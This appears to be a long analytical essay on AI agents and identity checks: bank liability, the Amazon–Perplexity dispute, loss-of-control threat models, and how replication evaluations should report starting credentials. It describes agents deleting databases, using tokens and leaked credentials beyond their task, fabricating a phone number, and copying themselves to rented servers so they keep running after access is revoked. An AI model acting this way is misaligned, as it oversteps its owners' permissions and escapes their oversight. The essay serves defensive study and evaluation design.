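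Agents using Poppy would identify themselves, which would make them easier to refuse than agents that log in with shared passwords. Meta is presumably betting that companies will admit agents they can recognise. Beliūnas (2026) gives some support for this in *Banks are locking out AI Agents and shifting the losses to customers*, a financial technology newsletter, saying that some of the banks blocking agents are also helping to design Meta's official way for agents to gain access.

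Banks in Hong Kong are among those working on "know your agent" checks. In October 2026 the city's largest bank, HSBC, completed a trial of agent micropayments with Ant Digital Technologies in which it ran its checks in real time as part of the payment, according to a headline on the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn. A check at that point could catch a problem that a login check can't, because the bank knows the amount and the payee by then. The trial is better evidence that the technology works than that it would stop a dishonest agent, since both companies wanted the payments to succeed.

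### An agent told to pay $200 that pays $2,000

Suppose a customer gives an agent a banking login and asks it to pay a plumber $200. The agent misreads the invoice and pays $2,000. Somebody has to bear the extra $1,800, at least until the plumber returns it.

If the customer had asked a nephew, the answer would be fairly clear. Regulation E, the US rule on electronic transfers, treats the nephew like the friend with the borrowed debit card. Its official commentary covers almost exactly this case. When a family member or co-worker exceeds the authority the consumer gave them, the consumer is fully liable until they tell the bank to stop honouring that person's transfers. The bank would owe nothing, and the customer would have to recover the $1,800 from the plumber or the nephew.

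Software is harder to fit in, because the rule concerns transfers by a "person", which it defines as a human being or an organisation. A court could read the agent's payment in at least three ways:

- **The agent is a tool.** The customer made the transfer, just as if they had typed an extra zero, and bears the loss. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which every state except New York has adopted, lends this some support. It recognises "electronic agents", programs that act without a person reviewing each step, and in general attributes their actions to whoever uses them.
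- **The company that runs the agent is the person.** A company counts as one under the rule. The customer gave it access, so the customer bears the loss, as with the nephew.
- **The company had no authority and the customer never gave it access.** The customer might argue that they typed the password into a browser whose maker promises not to read it. If that argument worked, the transfer could be unauthorized, and a customer who reported it promptly would lose at most $50.

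The customer loses on the first two readings, and the third is somewhat hard to justify, so the banks probably have the better argument when the error is a simple mistake. The outcome is much less clear when a criminal causes the error, for example with an invoice that contains hidden instructions to send $2,000 to the criminal's account. Consumers are protected when a fraudster tricks them into revealing a login, but here the fraudster never gets the login and only influences an agent that has it.

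If the nephew's rule applies, a customer who tells the bank that an agent is no longer authorized is not liable for what the agent does afterward. But if the agent uses the customer's password, the bank can refuse its transfers only if it can recognise them. Otherwise the bank has to lock the customer's login or accept the risk. This gives banks a reason to prefer agents that have their own credentials, whatever they think about deposits.

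The customer could also try to recover the money from the agent's developer. 财联社 notes that no US federal law fully sets out how developers, users and the companies that deploy agents should share responsibility for losses. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told a House committee in September 2026 that AI companies should not get immunity and should be accountable for their products. For now, much depends on the developer's terms. Ant's promise to cover losses when an agent misreads an instruction would cover the plumber's case, but it applies to Ant's own business accounts.

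### Can a bank's terms put the loss on the customer?

Banks have begun to state in writing who is responsible when customers use AI agents. Dimon warned in October that customers who authorize an outside agent are responsible for that decision. The next month Wells Fargo told customers they are responsible for what their agents do with their money, according to PYMNTS's *Wells Fargo Tells Customers They Are Responsible for AI Agents* (2026). Beliūnas argues that under Regulation E, sharing a password in effect transfers liability to the customer.

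Such terms may have less legal effect than they appear to. US law does not let a bank remove by contract a consumer's protection against unauthorized transfers, and a consumer's carelessness, such as writing a PIN on a card, does not raise the limit on what they can lose. Whether the customer bears the loss from the $2,000 payment therefore depends on whether the payment counts as authorized, not on the new term. Still, a customer who reads that they are responsible may never file a claim.

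In early December, PYMNTS's *Regulators Take Closer Look at Banks’ Agentic AI Policies* (2026) reported that regulators were examining banks' policies on liability for agents. A day later, PYMNTS's *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (2026) described a state inquiry into whether major banks are unfairly shifting losses to customers who let agents into their accounts. Lawyers interviewed for Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* expect agents to test the limits of consumer protection law and lead to litigation.

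### Is the customer's permission enough?

A bank can refuse an agent at the login page, but that doesn't settle whether it is illegal for the agent to get in anyway with the customer's permission. Amazon raised this question in November 2025, when it sued the AI company Perplexity over Comet, a browser with an agent that can shop in a user's Amazon account. Amazon sued under federal and California laws against unauthorized access to computers. It alleged that Comet's agent presented itself as an ordinary Chrome browser, and that when Amazon put up a technical barrier, Perplexity released an update within a day to get around it.

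Perplexity argued in a public post, *Bullying is Not Innovation*, that an assistant working for a user has that user's permissions, and that a shop should not discriminate between customers by the software they choose. It also accused Amazon of wanting people to keep looking at advertisements, which an agent would skip. This resembles the accusation about banks and deposits.

In March 2026 a federal judge found strong evidence that Perplexity's Comet entered Amazon accounts with the user's permission but without Amazon's. She ordered Perplexity, for the time being, to keep its agent out of the password-protected parts of Amazon's site. An appeals court put the order on hold within days.

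Amazon's strongest precedent is the same appeals court's 2016 decision in Facebook v. Power Ventures. Power Ventures logged in to Facebook accounts with their owners' consent, and the court held that this became unlawful once Facebook had told the company in writing to stop. The court compared Power Ventures to someone who has a friend's key and permission to open the friend's safe deposit box. If the bank throws that person out for carrying a shotgun, the friend's permission doesn't entitle them to come back in. Perplexity can reply that an agent in the user's own browser is more like the user's own hand than a visitor with a key, and that Power Ventures collected data on its own machines for its own promotion.

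The dispute has since spread. 金融界 reports that Amazon accused Muse in September 2026 of breaking its site's rules, that Delta no longer lets customers book flights through agents, and that Yelp admits only agent companies that pay.

If Amazon's argument prevails, a bank could write to Meta or Perplexity and tell them to keep their agents out, so it would not have to detect every agent itself. A customer's consent would be no defence if the companies continued. This would be a strong control over companies with offices, lawyers and a reputation to protect. It would not stop a fraudster who runs an agent at home, or an agent that nobody controls. Against those, the bank would still depend on limits and confirmations that apply to everyone who logs in.

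## When an agent exceeds its instructions while holding someone's accounts

Limits and confirmations still apply to an agent that departs from its owner's instructions. Such an agent is the hardest case for the thesis that identity checks mainly stop autonomous rogue agents, because it doesn't have to pass an identity check even though nobody is knowingly helping it.

An agent that exceeds its instructions while holding someone's accounts doesn't contradict the thesis, which claims only that the checks stop rogue agents with neither accounts nor helpers. But that claim matters much less if most agents that go wrong have someone's accounts at the time. They probably will, because people set up agents to do work, and almost any useful work requires access to something.

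### The agent that escapes and the agent that was let in

In *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) describe two ways people could lose control of an AI agent. They interviewed 14 experts to find out whether outsiders could detect such an agent from the traces it leaves. The paper excludes misuse, so no human directs the harm in either threat model.

In the first, a "power-seeking agent" escapes its developer's control and gathers resources such as money and computing power. The example is an agent that runs inside an AI company and expects its developer to modify it or shut it down. It starts copies of itself outside the company and later pays for more computing power with cryptocurrency. This agent has to get resources from companies that don't know it, so it may face identity checks at several points.

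In the second threat model, "institutional compromise", an organisation deliberately deploys an agent, which then exceeds its remit. In the paper's example, a defence ministry gives an agent access to its inventories, purchasing and transport. The agent pursues its efficiency targets too aggressively and starts rerouting supplies according to its own assessment of threats. Officials ask about this and accept its explanations. Months later, forward positions run short during a conflict, and by then the ministry depends on the agent too heavily to undo its decisions quickly. The ministry had given the agent all the access it used, so the agent never had to open an account.

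Bollinger and colleagues say the second threat "requires no capability that does not already exist". An escaped agent has to get out, find money and keep itself running, whereas a deployed agent only has to do its job with broad permissions, pursue a target that doesn't quite match what the organisation wants, and produce work that looks acceptable to reviewers. Companies already sell agents that can do this. Staff add to the risk because they tend to check an agent less carefully once it has proved useful, and they gradually leave more decisions to it.

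Some of their evidence comes from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank that searched more than 183,000 publicly shared transcripts of people using AI systems. It found 698 credible incidents related to scheming between October 2025 and March 2026, including models that disregarded instructions or deceived users. The monthly number rose almost fivefold over that time. This is good evidence that deployed models sometimes behave this way. The increase is harder to interpret, because people choose which transcripts to share and more people were using agents by the end.

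The claim that no new capability is needed is convincing for small departures from instructions. It is less well supported for an agent that quietly takes over a ministry's decisions, because the paper's only support there is an invented scenario. Bollinger and colleagues acknowledge that they could not test their framework against real losses of control, because nobody has confirmed one.

The two threat models meet when a deployed agent starts to acquire computing power, network access or financial instruments outside the organisation without permission. Bollinger and colleagues treat this as a move from the second threat to the first, and they want monitors to watch for it because the agent then starts leaving traces that outsiders can see. It also starts dealing with companies that may ask who it is. Identity checks, which made no difference while the agent stayed inside the organisation,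 therefore start to matter again at about the point where the agent becomes harder to contain.

### What agents have done with other people's access

An outage at AWS in December 2025 is probably the best-known case of a deployed agent exceeding its instructions, although Amazon disputes that description. The Financial Times reported that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make certain changes and that it decided to "delete and recreate the environment". According to Reuters, the newspaper's sources said this caused a 13-hour interruption to a system used by customers. Bollinger and colleagues cite the outage as a small-scale version of institutional compromise.

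Amazon blames "misconfigured access controls" and says the cause was user error, not AI. According to its statement, the interruption affected only Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their AWS spending, in one of the company's 39 regions, and no customers contacted Amazon about it. Amazon calls the interruption brief but doesn't say how long it lasted. The Decoder reports that Amazon also told the Financial Times the engineer had "broader permissions than expected".

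The two explanations differ mostly about who was to blame. In both, an agent was using someone's permissions, which were broad enough to allow serious damage. Amazon's explanation strengthens the point about inherited access, since an agent that works with an engineer's permissions also inherits any mistakes in how the company set them. Amazon responded by requiring a second person to review access to live systems, which is an account-use control. The outage is weaker evidence for the slow compromise in the defence ministry example, because a tool that stops working is easy to notice.

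In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a company that serves car-rental businesses, along with its backups. The agent, made by Cursor and reportedly running on Claude Opus 4.6, was supposed to be working on a test version of the system. According to the AI Incident Database, it deleted the data from PocketOS's hosting company, Railway, using an API token with broad permissions. PocketOS had reportedly created the token to manage web domains, and the agent found it in a file unrelated to its task. Railway later helped recover the data and improve the safeguards.

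Nobody had given the agent that token for this job, but it had the same owner as everything else the agent was using. An agent can therefore use any password or key it can find, as well as those its owner meant to give it. Even if Railway had known exactly who its customer was, it could still have carried out the deletion. A token that really was limited to web domains would have prevented it.

Other agents have used credentials that belonged to strangers. Anthropic examined four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they had no internet access, but the misconfigured tests gave it to them. In one incident, Mythos 5 used leaked credentials to enter a security company's database. In another, Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the exercise allowed it to attack.

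When researchers reran parts of the incidents with altered evidence, Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often if there were clues that nobody had authorized the attack. Mythos 5 stopped only when the evidence that it was on the real internet was unambiguous. In a simulated version of one test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has asked Claude to carry out a cyberattack and its usual safeguards are on.

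A month later, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described milder cases. Claude had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, reached data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around the limits of its own web tool. Anthropic found minimal real-world impact. In most of these cases, the agent worked around a restriction, so they provide less evidence of how agents treat accounts that people have lent them.

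Claude Haiku 4.5 used a form to tell a local police department that it might have information about a homicide, and left the name and contact fields blank, according to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026). Police have good reasons to accept anonymous tips, but a service that lets people remain anonymous can't use identity checks to keep agents out.

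AI companies also have to worry about agents on their own systems. In May 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced models, reported on the risk of rogue deployments, in which agents run inside an AI company without its permission.

Anthropic found no sign that the models in its four incidents had goals beyond their assigned tasks, and the coding agents also seem to have been trying to finish their work. Strictly speaking, then, none of these was an autonomous rogue agent. They took unauthorized steps to complete authorized tasks. This distinction is important for predicting what an agent will do next, but it doesn't affect the result of an identity check.

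### An agent that fits in 50 kilobytes

An agent can outlast its owner's permission only if it keeps running somewhere, but it may not need to copy its model there. *Personality Self-Replicators*, a 2026 forum post, makes this argument about OpenClaw, an open-source program that turns a language model into an agent. Each OpenClaw agent is distinguished from others by a few text files, about 50 kilobytes in total, that describe its personality and instructions. The program is free to download, and the model runs on the servers of a company that sells access to it.

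The post gives a harmless example. Alice tells her agent, BobClaw, to copy itself to DigitalOcean, a cloud company where she has an account. While she sleeps, the agent uses her login to rent a server, installs OpenClaw, copies its files across and starts the new version. Alice is now paying for two BobClaws with the same personality and instructions.

In this example Alice asked for the copy. If the agent had made one without being asked, the technical steps would have been the same, and DigitalOcean would have seen the same customer and payment details. The post's main concern is copies that nobody supervises, either because the owner isn't paying attention or because the agent has moved to a system that no person directly controls.

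Copying an agent's files is far easier than copying a model. The post estimates that even the files of an agent with a long history and to-do list would be less than a millionth the size of a large model's. Running an agent also costs less than running a model's chips. Bollinger and colleagues estimate that a very active agent might generate 5 million tokens (fragments of words) a day, at a cost of about $75 at the prices they used. That is about a fiftieth of the $3,840 a day for the chips that a very large model might need.

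In return for the saving, the agent depends on a model provider that processes all of its reasoning and can close its account. The post also suggests that hosting companies look for servers that make frequent calls to model providers, although many ordinary apps make such calls too. An agent that loses one provider can switch to another, and as openly available models improve, more hosts will be able to supply a capable model.

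In this version of the threat, the identity barrier depends heavily on what model providers require of their customers. According to Bollinger and colleagues, it is currently possible to buy access to commercial models under a pseudonym. They also describe the few companies that run the most capable models as the most reliable place to detect a rogue agent. If both points are right, identity checks are fairly weak where they could help most.

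The post compares these agents to computer viruses, which cause a lot of expense and trouble without endangering humanity, and predicts scams, spam and wasted computing power. It also warns that the problem could grow by selection, since the agents best at spreading will leave the most copies. The UK AI Security Institute's RepliBench tests already include a version of this threat in which the agent relies on a commercial model instead of copying one.

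### When the agent needs an identity again

An agent with access to someone else's accounts can do a lot without identifying itself. Identity checks can still block it when it tries to open an account at another company, when it needs more than its principal's limits allow, or when the principal revokes its access.

An agent can use the owner's card and messages to get through many companies' sign-up forms, but not to open an account with a company that requires a live selfie matched to a passport. For that, the agent would have to involve the owner or find someone else to complete the check.

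Mythos 5 ran into a modest version of this barrier during the incident in which it reached the security company's database. To open an account on a public software repository, it needed an email address, and to register one it needed a phone number. It tried to pay for a number and failed. It then found a free email provider with looser requirements, and the repository accepted that address. The phone check protected only the email provider that used it.

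Sometimes a form asks for information that nobody checks. Bollinger and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers asked an agent to develop an iPhone app and publish it in the App Store. In one instance the agent made up a phone number when it could have asked its operators for the real one, and they found out only when they analysed the logs afterward. Sending a code to the number would have revealed the problem immediately.

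An agent that outgrows the account owner's limits is less certain to trigger an identity check. Card limits and cloud quotas don't verify identity, and an agent that needs little may never reach them. One that does must either find another source of money or request a higher limit in the owner's name, which gives the company a chance to contact the owner. *Personality Self-Replicators* suggests that financial companies consider when signs of an agent should trigger stricter identity checks. A sudden request for a higher limit would be a reasonable time for one, since most customers wouldn't have to repeat the check.

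Revoking access has the largest effect. Once the owner has withdrawn all of the agent's access, the agent is in the same position as an AI with nobody behind it, except that it keeps whatever it obtained while it had access.

### Noticing after one day or after thirty

Suppose the owner of a small online shop gives an agent access to her email, her cloud account and a card with a monthly limit of $3,000. She asks it to keep the shop's website running. The agent concludes that the site would be safer if a second agent watched it too, so it copies its files to a new server and starts the copy, which she never asked it to do. The copy adds $80 a day to her card: $75 for access to a commercial model and an illustrative $5 for the server.

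If a payment alert leads her to notice after one day, she has lost $80. She stops the copy by withdrawing the agent's access, deleting the server and replacing the key for the model. Even if the copy's files survive somewhere, they do nothing until someone or something runs them on a server with access to a model. An agent with no card would have to find companies willing to provide both.

Suppose she notices only when the card statement arrives after thirty days. By then the copy has cost her $2,400, which is within the card's limit, so nothing has blocked it. An agent that started a second copy on day 11 would have drawn attention sooner, because the daily cost would have doubled to $160 and the card would have reached its limit on day 24.

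Withdrawing access on day 30 still works if the copy depends entirely on her accounts. The harder case is one where the agent has used the month to prepare. Suppose it signed up in her name with a second hosting company and a second model provider, and paid them $400 in advance with her card. Cancelling the card would not stop a copy running there. It could continue until the credit ran out:

```
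days left = money the owner can't withdraw / daily running cost
          = $400 / $80
          = 5 days
```

She could stop it sooner by closing those accounts, if she knew about them. The payments are on her card statement and the receipts probably went to her inbox. Since the accounts are in her name, the companies should accept her as the customer.

| | She notices after one day | She notices after thirty days |
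|---|---|---|
| Cost on her card | $80 | $2,400, or $2,800 if the agent also bought credit elsewhere |
| What she has to close | The agent's access and one server | The same, plus any accounts it opened in her name |
| How long a copy can keep running | Until she deletes the server or replaces the key | Up to five days on the prepaid credit |
| What the agent needs after that | A host and a model provider that will accept it without her card | The same |

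The delay gives the agent more time and more of her money, but it doesn't make the final step easier. To keep running indefinitely, the copy would need an income of $80 a day that she couldn't access. The blogging agent cited by Qu and colleagues earned just over a third of that. A more capable agent might earn enough, and might take payment in cryptocurrency. It would then be the kind of self-supporting agent that identity checks are supposed to prevent, and its owner's money would have paid for its start.

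The example also assumes that the harm takes time. An agent can delete a database or send a confidential file to the wrong person in seconds, without needing a new account. Noticing after one day would not have prevented the loss at PocketOS. Identity checks don't stop this kind of harm, because the agent finishes before it has to pass another one.

### A responsible human is not enough

When a hosting company investigates the shop owner's unexpected servers, it traces them to her through its records. The identity check has worked as intended, since she is a real person who owns the account. But she didn't decide to start the copy, and punishing her would do little to prevent another copy unless she had been careless.

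In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) distinguish "thin" identity, which links an AI's actions to a human principal, from "thick" identity, which distinguishes AI agents from one another by their goals. They compare thin identity to the know-your-customer rules in finance and consider it essential, because a court can't ask whether a person was negligent until it knows who sent the agent. But they argue that it would solve only a small share of the problems agents will cause.

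Arbel and colleagues' case is partly practical, because the person behind an agent may be dead, abroad, hard to find or unable to pay. The more important part concerns people who are easy to find and have done nothing wrong. The paper imagines a legal system that could punish Walmart when an employee committed murder but could not punish the employee. Walmart often can't know what an employee is planning or watch everyone all the time, whereas the employee can choose not to commit the murder. Someone who uses an agent is in a similar position to Walmart. They can choose it carefully and give it clear instructions, but there would be little point in having an agent if they had to check every decision.

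Arbel and colleagues conclude that the law needs a way to impose consequences on agents themselves. This requires agents to pursue goals and to change course when an action's consequences get worse for them, but not to be conscious. The researchers say today's agents already meet these requirements.

It is hard to know which agent to penalize. Arbel and colleagues illustrate the problem with twins, Anna and Betty. If Anna is always blamed for what Betty does, and Betty doesn't care about Anna, Betty has no reason to behave. If the twins are content as long as either gets what she wants, punishing one won't work either. The shop owner faces the second problem because her agent and its copy have the same instructions. If she shuts down only one, the other will continue the project.

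Arbel and colleagues propose an "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, which humans would own and AIs would run. It could hold money, sign contracts and be sued. It would act through a digital certificate, so anyone dealing with it could trace its actions to the human owners. The agents running it would also have something to lose, because a court could take the money and computing power they need to pursue their goals. Arbel and colleagues expect those agents to share control only with others that have the same goals, since a mistake could lose them everything the company owns. Over time, each A-corp would behave like a single agent that the law could identify and deter.

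This is a clever answer to the problem of copies, but it relies on agents that plan ahead. An agent created for one afternoon's work has no savings to protect. The coding agent that deleted PocketOS's data was apparently trying to fix a fault, and the threat of a fine would have deterred it only if it had recognised that it was about to do something wrong.

An A-corp would also give agents money and accounts of their own, which the copy lacks once the shop owner cuts off its access to hers. The legal scholar Lynn LoPucki has called for a ban on businesses run by algorithms, arguing that they would be useful mostly for crime and could move to wherever regulation is weakest. Arbel and colleagues reply that governments could require A-corps to follow the rules before they get access to American markets or computing power. Registration as an A-corp would then be another identity check, and how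 well it worked against a rogue agent would depend on how many sellers of computing power required it.

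## What assessments of dangerous capabilities should assume and report

Developers and government institutes test AI models for dangerous capabilities, and some of those tests measure whether an agent could get money and computing power. If an agent in such a test can't get past a cloud company's sign-up form because it has no payment card, the developer can fairly report that an agent with no accounts failed to rent a server.

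The failed sign-up is evidence about little other than agents that have no person supporting them. It is a mistake to cite it as reassurance about a fraudster's agent, or about an agent that already works in its owner's cloud account, because neither would have to find a card.

The opposite mistake is to treat an agent's success with a verified account it was given as evidence that it could survive on its own. In 2024 OpenAI tested GPT-4o on tasks related to copying itself and acquiring resources. In one task, the agent had access to an account on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, and had to load an open-source language model there. GPT-4o scored 0% on the tasks over 100 trials, although it completed some of the smaller steps.

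Models have improved at this kind of work. Bollinger and colleagues cite a 2025 benchmark, SOCK, on which models started copies on rented cloud machines and wrote programs that spread themselves. But a pass on the Azure task would show only that a model could use somebody's account, not that it could open the account, pay the bill or find a replacement after Microsoft closed it. In Qu and colleagues' terms, such an agent might have the technical skill of a third-level agent but still depend on a sponsor, as a first-level agent does.

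The usual name for this group of abilities, "autonomous replication and adaptation", makes the confusion more likely. METR (2024) reports that it introduced the term in 2023 for the capabilities an agent needs to acquire and manage resources, evade shutdown and adapt to new challenges. An agent that starts with an account can skip much of the work of acquiring resources and still do well on the rest.

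### Stating what the agent started with

Evaluators can prevent both mistakes by publishing the agent's starting credentials with every result. Most tests fall into three categories. In the first, the agent has no credentials and has to get every account itself. In the second, it has delegated credentials, meaning it starts with accounts that a real person or company has opened. In the third, it has a human helper who can do what it can't, such as holding a passport up to a camera.

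The category needs some detail to be useful, since a cloud account with a $200 limit is very different from a company's main account. The entry for an invented test might look like this:

```
Starting credentials:  delegated
Accounts:              one cloud account, verified in the tester's name
Limits:                $200 in total; small machines only
Also within reach:     the tester's mailbox, including login codes
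Human help:            none
Held at the end:       one new access key, valid until deleted
```

Evaluators can easily forget to report what access an agent still has when a test ends. Two agents can get the same score even though only one has kept a credential. *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (2026) points out that one permitted purchase can create a lasting credential or a new place to run programs, with effects that continue after the transaction. It proposes that an agent should need separate permission to use what it has bought. In the paper's tests, the proposed system let all 20 harmless sequences of actions finish and blocked all 40 unsafe ones.

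The term "no credentials" can also mislead, because the tester nearly always pays for the model and the machine it runs on. The agent therefore starts with somewhere to run, which a rogue agent that had lost its host would not have.

The next table matches the three starting conditions to the threats.

| Threat | Result with no credentials | Result with delegated credentials | Result with a human helper |
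|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous rogue agent that starts with nothing | The most relevant result | Relevant only to what it could do after getting an account | Relevant if it can pay or deceive someone |
| Autonomous rogue agent with inherited credentials | Relevant after the owner has withdrawn all access | The most relevant result until then | Relevant if it needs an account that the owner's details can't open |
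| Misuse | Says little, because a person can supply an identity | The most relevant result when one account is enough | Relevant when the misuser needs more identities |
| Human-assisted pathway | Shows where the agent would need help | Relevant after the helper hands over an account | The most relevant result |

Inherited credentials need their own row because even an escaping agent may start with some. In the escape scenario that Bollinger and colleagues describe, the agent first gets more computing power by submitting ordinary-looking requests inside the AI company, then uses compromised API credentials to copy itself to outside servers. A test that starts the agent with no credentials would put it in a situation that this agent faces only weeks later, if at all.

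### How an identity check can hide a better model

The following numbers are purely illustrative. Suppose an agent has to complete five steps to keep a copy of itself running on a rented server. One is the identity check, which it passes 5% of the time. The others are choosing a provider, installing the software, copying its files and restarting after a crash, and it succeeds at each of these 80% of the time. An agent with delegated credentials skips the check. A newer model then raises the success rate on the other four steps to 95%, but is no better at the check:

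```
                         Older model              Newer model
No credentials           0.80^4 × 0.05 =  2%      0.95^4 × 0.05 =  4%
Delegated credentials    0.80^4        = 41%      0.95^4        = 81%
```

The UK AI Security Institute normally runs each task ten times per model. With delegated credentials, the older model would complete the chain in about four of those runs and the newer one in about eight, so the improvement is obvious. Without credentials, the older model has an 81% chance of failing all ten runs and the newer model has a 66% chance. The most likely outcome is that both score zero and the developer sees no change.

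The success rate roughly doubles in both rows, but the test without credentials would need about a thousand runs of each model to reliably detect the improvement from 2% to 4%.

The hidden improvement matters if the check becomes easier to avoid. If a freelancer sells the newer model a working cloud account, its chance of completing the chain rises from 4% to 81%, even though the model has not changed. A developer who had seen only the zeros would not expect such a large increase.

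Multiplying the success rates for each step assumes that the steps are independent, but success at one step probably changes the odds at the next. Suppose the older model does everything right in half its runs, and in the other half succeeds at each step only 60% of the time. Its average is still 80% per step, but with delegated credentials it completes the chain 56% of the time, rather than the 41% that multiplying gives. Multiplying can also overstate the chance of success. For example, an agent that gets an account with a false identity may lose it two steps later, when the company checks again.

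The 5% for the identity check is even harder to interpret, because three different situations would each give about 5% in a test that allowed one attempt at a randomly chosen company. If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of success, an agent that tries 20 companies has a 64% chance of getting past at least one. If the agent fails because no official record of it exists, trying more companies won't help. If one company in 20 hardly checks at all, an agent that finds that company gets in every time.

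*A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) multiplies success rates on separate sub-tasks to estimate how well a model can replicate itself. The sub-tasks include finding the agent's files, retrieving the model's weights (the large files that contain what it has learned), copying files between machines and starting the copy. An agent does all of these on machines it can already reach, so the estimate is closest to the delegated condition. Evaluators who combine results this way should also run the whole chain at least once in each condition they report, to see how far off the estimate is.

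### Capability, affordances and permissions

*The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), published by Apollo Research, makes a useful distinction between a system's "affordances" and its "permissions". Affordances are the resources and opportunities it has for affecting the world, such as internet access or an email account. Permissions are the actions it has authority to take with them. An agent might be able to open a social media site but have no permission to post, or have permission to post but no way to reach the site.

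In one of their examples, which nearly describes starting credentials, an AI system that can create cloud accounts and manage credentials can allocate resources to itself or raise its own level of access.

Stix and colleagues define a capability as what a system can do under ideal conditions, when testers have drawn out its best performance and given it enough resources. An agent that fails because it has no payment card didn't have enough resources, so its failure doesn't show a lack of capability. Testing an agent with delegated credentials therefore comes closer to measuring capability than testing it without them, which measures the combined effect of the model and the obstacle. Both results are useful, but a developer whose safety rules depend on a model's capability should use the result with delegated credentials.

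The playbook focuses on access because it is easier to see and change than capabilities, and because researchers disagree about which capabilities could lead to a loss of control, how much of each is dangerous and how they add up. For each affordance, Stix and colleagues recommend that deployers ask whether the task requires it and what else it makes possible, then restrict permissions to the minimum. They also expect that more advanced systems may manipulate users into granting more permissions. An agent that starts a test with delegated credentials could therefore have a human helper by the end, and evaluators should record it if this happens.

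Stix and colleagues concede that restrictions make an agent less useful, so the pressure to relax them will grow. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* predicts similar pressure. It lists permission to start financial transactions and open online accounts among the conditions that affect how severe a loss of control could be.

There is some evidence that access is widening. The UK AI Security Institute classified more than 1,000 public tools that connect agents to financial services, and found that new ones increasingly let agents carry out transactions as well as read data. The rise was sharpest between June and July 2025. The count relies on what publishers say their tools can do and doesn't measure how many people use them. Still, fewer and fewer of the agents people use seem to resemble a test agent with no accounts.

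### What published tests say about credentials

Published tests vary a lot in how clearly they describe the agent's starting position. The UK AI Security Institute doesn't state which accounts models held at the start of each of its self-replication tasks. It sensibly withholds the details of high-risk tasks to prevent misuse, but disclosing whether a model started with a delegated cloud account would give criminals little help and would change how readers understand the scores.

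OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for a model released in September, describes several tests in which agents already have access to accounts. In one set, the agent works in realistic email, messaging, project management and sales applications. The tasks contain traps, such as ambiguous instructions and confusing permissions, but each can be completed safely.

GPT-6 Astra made unauthorized transactions in 6.8% of the relevant tests, compared with 38.0% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. When OpenAI also gave the models a policy on when to ask the user for confirmation, the rates fell to 4.3% for Astra and 7.4% for Sol. Sol's result therefore depended heavily on an instruction unrelated to its identity or skill. The tests used deliberately difficult tasks, so ordinary users should see far fewer unauthorized transactions. But these rates are much more direct evidence about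 the threat from inherited credentials than a failed sign-up is.

An evaluator also has to know which credentials an agent could find. OpenAI simulated how GPT-6 Astra would have handled more than 54,000 of its employees' past coding tasks. In one case, an agent asked to investigate duplicate notifications found a secret token in a running service's settings and used it to read Slack messages, although nobody had clearly allowed this. A list of the accounts the tester meant to provide would not have included that token. Serious problems were rare, with 34 flags for GPT-6 Astra compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but GPT-6 Astra received more flags for searching for credentials.

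OpenAI also tested how its "dots" respond when permissions change. These agents run continuously on their own cloud computers and use connected tools. In 49 tests, something changed partway through the task, such as the user revoking a permission. The agents responded correctly in 45, including all 17 in which a permission explicitly changed. In another test, the agents had to work out the limits of each task as they went from one to the next. When OpenAI increased the number of tasks in between from five to ten, the share of runs with moderate violations rose from 8.6% to 19.7%. This is a reason to test agents over long periods if they will keep the same accounts for months.

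These tests measure whether an agent stops when it should. A developer also needs to know what the agent could still do if it didn't stop. In a separate test for this, the evaluator withdraws the credentials and instructs the agent to continue.

The UK AI Security Institute tested GPT-6 Astra too, in simulations based on the supply-chain attacks that earlier models had attempted. The agent invented people to deceive software developers and tried to get malicious code into their projects. It did this in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. Other AI models simulated every website and tool, so whether an invented person got an account depended on the model simulating the website. The test is therefore much better evidence of what the agent will attempt than of whether a real sign-up process would stop it.

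METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* takes the opposite approach and starts from the access agents have in practice. METR assessed agents as Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using them internally. According to Robert Wiblin, who interviews AI researchers for a podcast, it concluded that agents at all four companies had the means, motive and opportunity to start minimal rogue deployments. An agent inside an AI company doesn't need a payment card to reach powerful chips, so testing whether it could sign up for an outside service would have added very little to this assessment.

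### Company thresholds

The large developers have published frameworks with capability thresholds that trigger stronger safeguards. OpenAI's definition of a "Critical" cyber capability at least specifies how much human help the model may have. A model qualifies if it can find and develop serious new exploits across many well-protected systems "without human intervention", or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets given only a high-level goal.

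Neither condition specifies accounts. A model might be able to plan and carry out an attack from a server somebody else rents, but be unable to rent one itself. Since OpenAI is trying to measure cyber skill, the sensible reading is that the tester should supply the server. OpenAI could easily add a sentence to make this explicit.

Other thresholds depend on unstated assumptions about access. Stix and colleagues quote one from Anthropic's 2025 framework, the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. A new researcher gets a company login and a computing budget, so a fair test would have to give the model something similar. Google DeepMind's comparable threshold concerned how much an AI system had already accelerated AI development, which happens almost entirely in the developer's own accounts.

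The layout of an assessment can make it harder to see how autonomy results relate to pathways to harm. Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5 covers autonomy tests in a chapter on AI research and development, and pathways to harm in a separate chapter on alignment. A line next to each autonomy result stating which credentials the agent started with would help readers decide which pathways the result bears on.

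### What a developer can claim from the identity barrier

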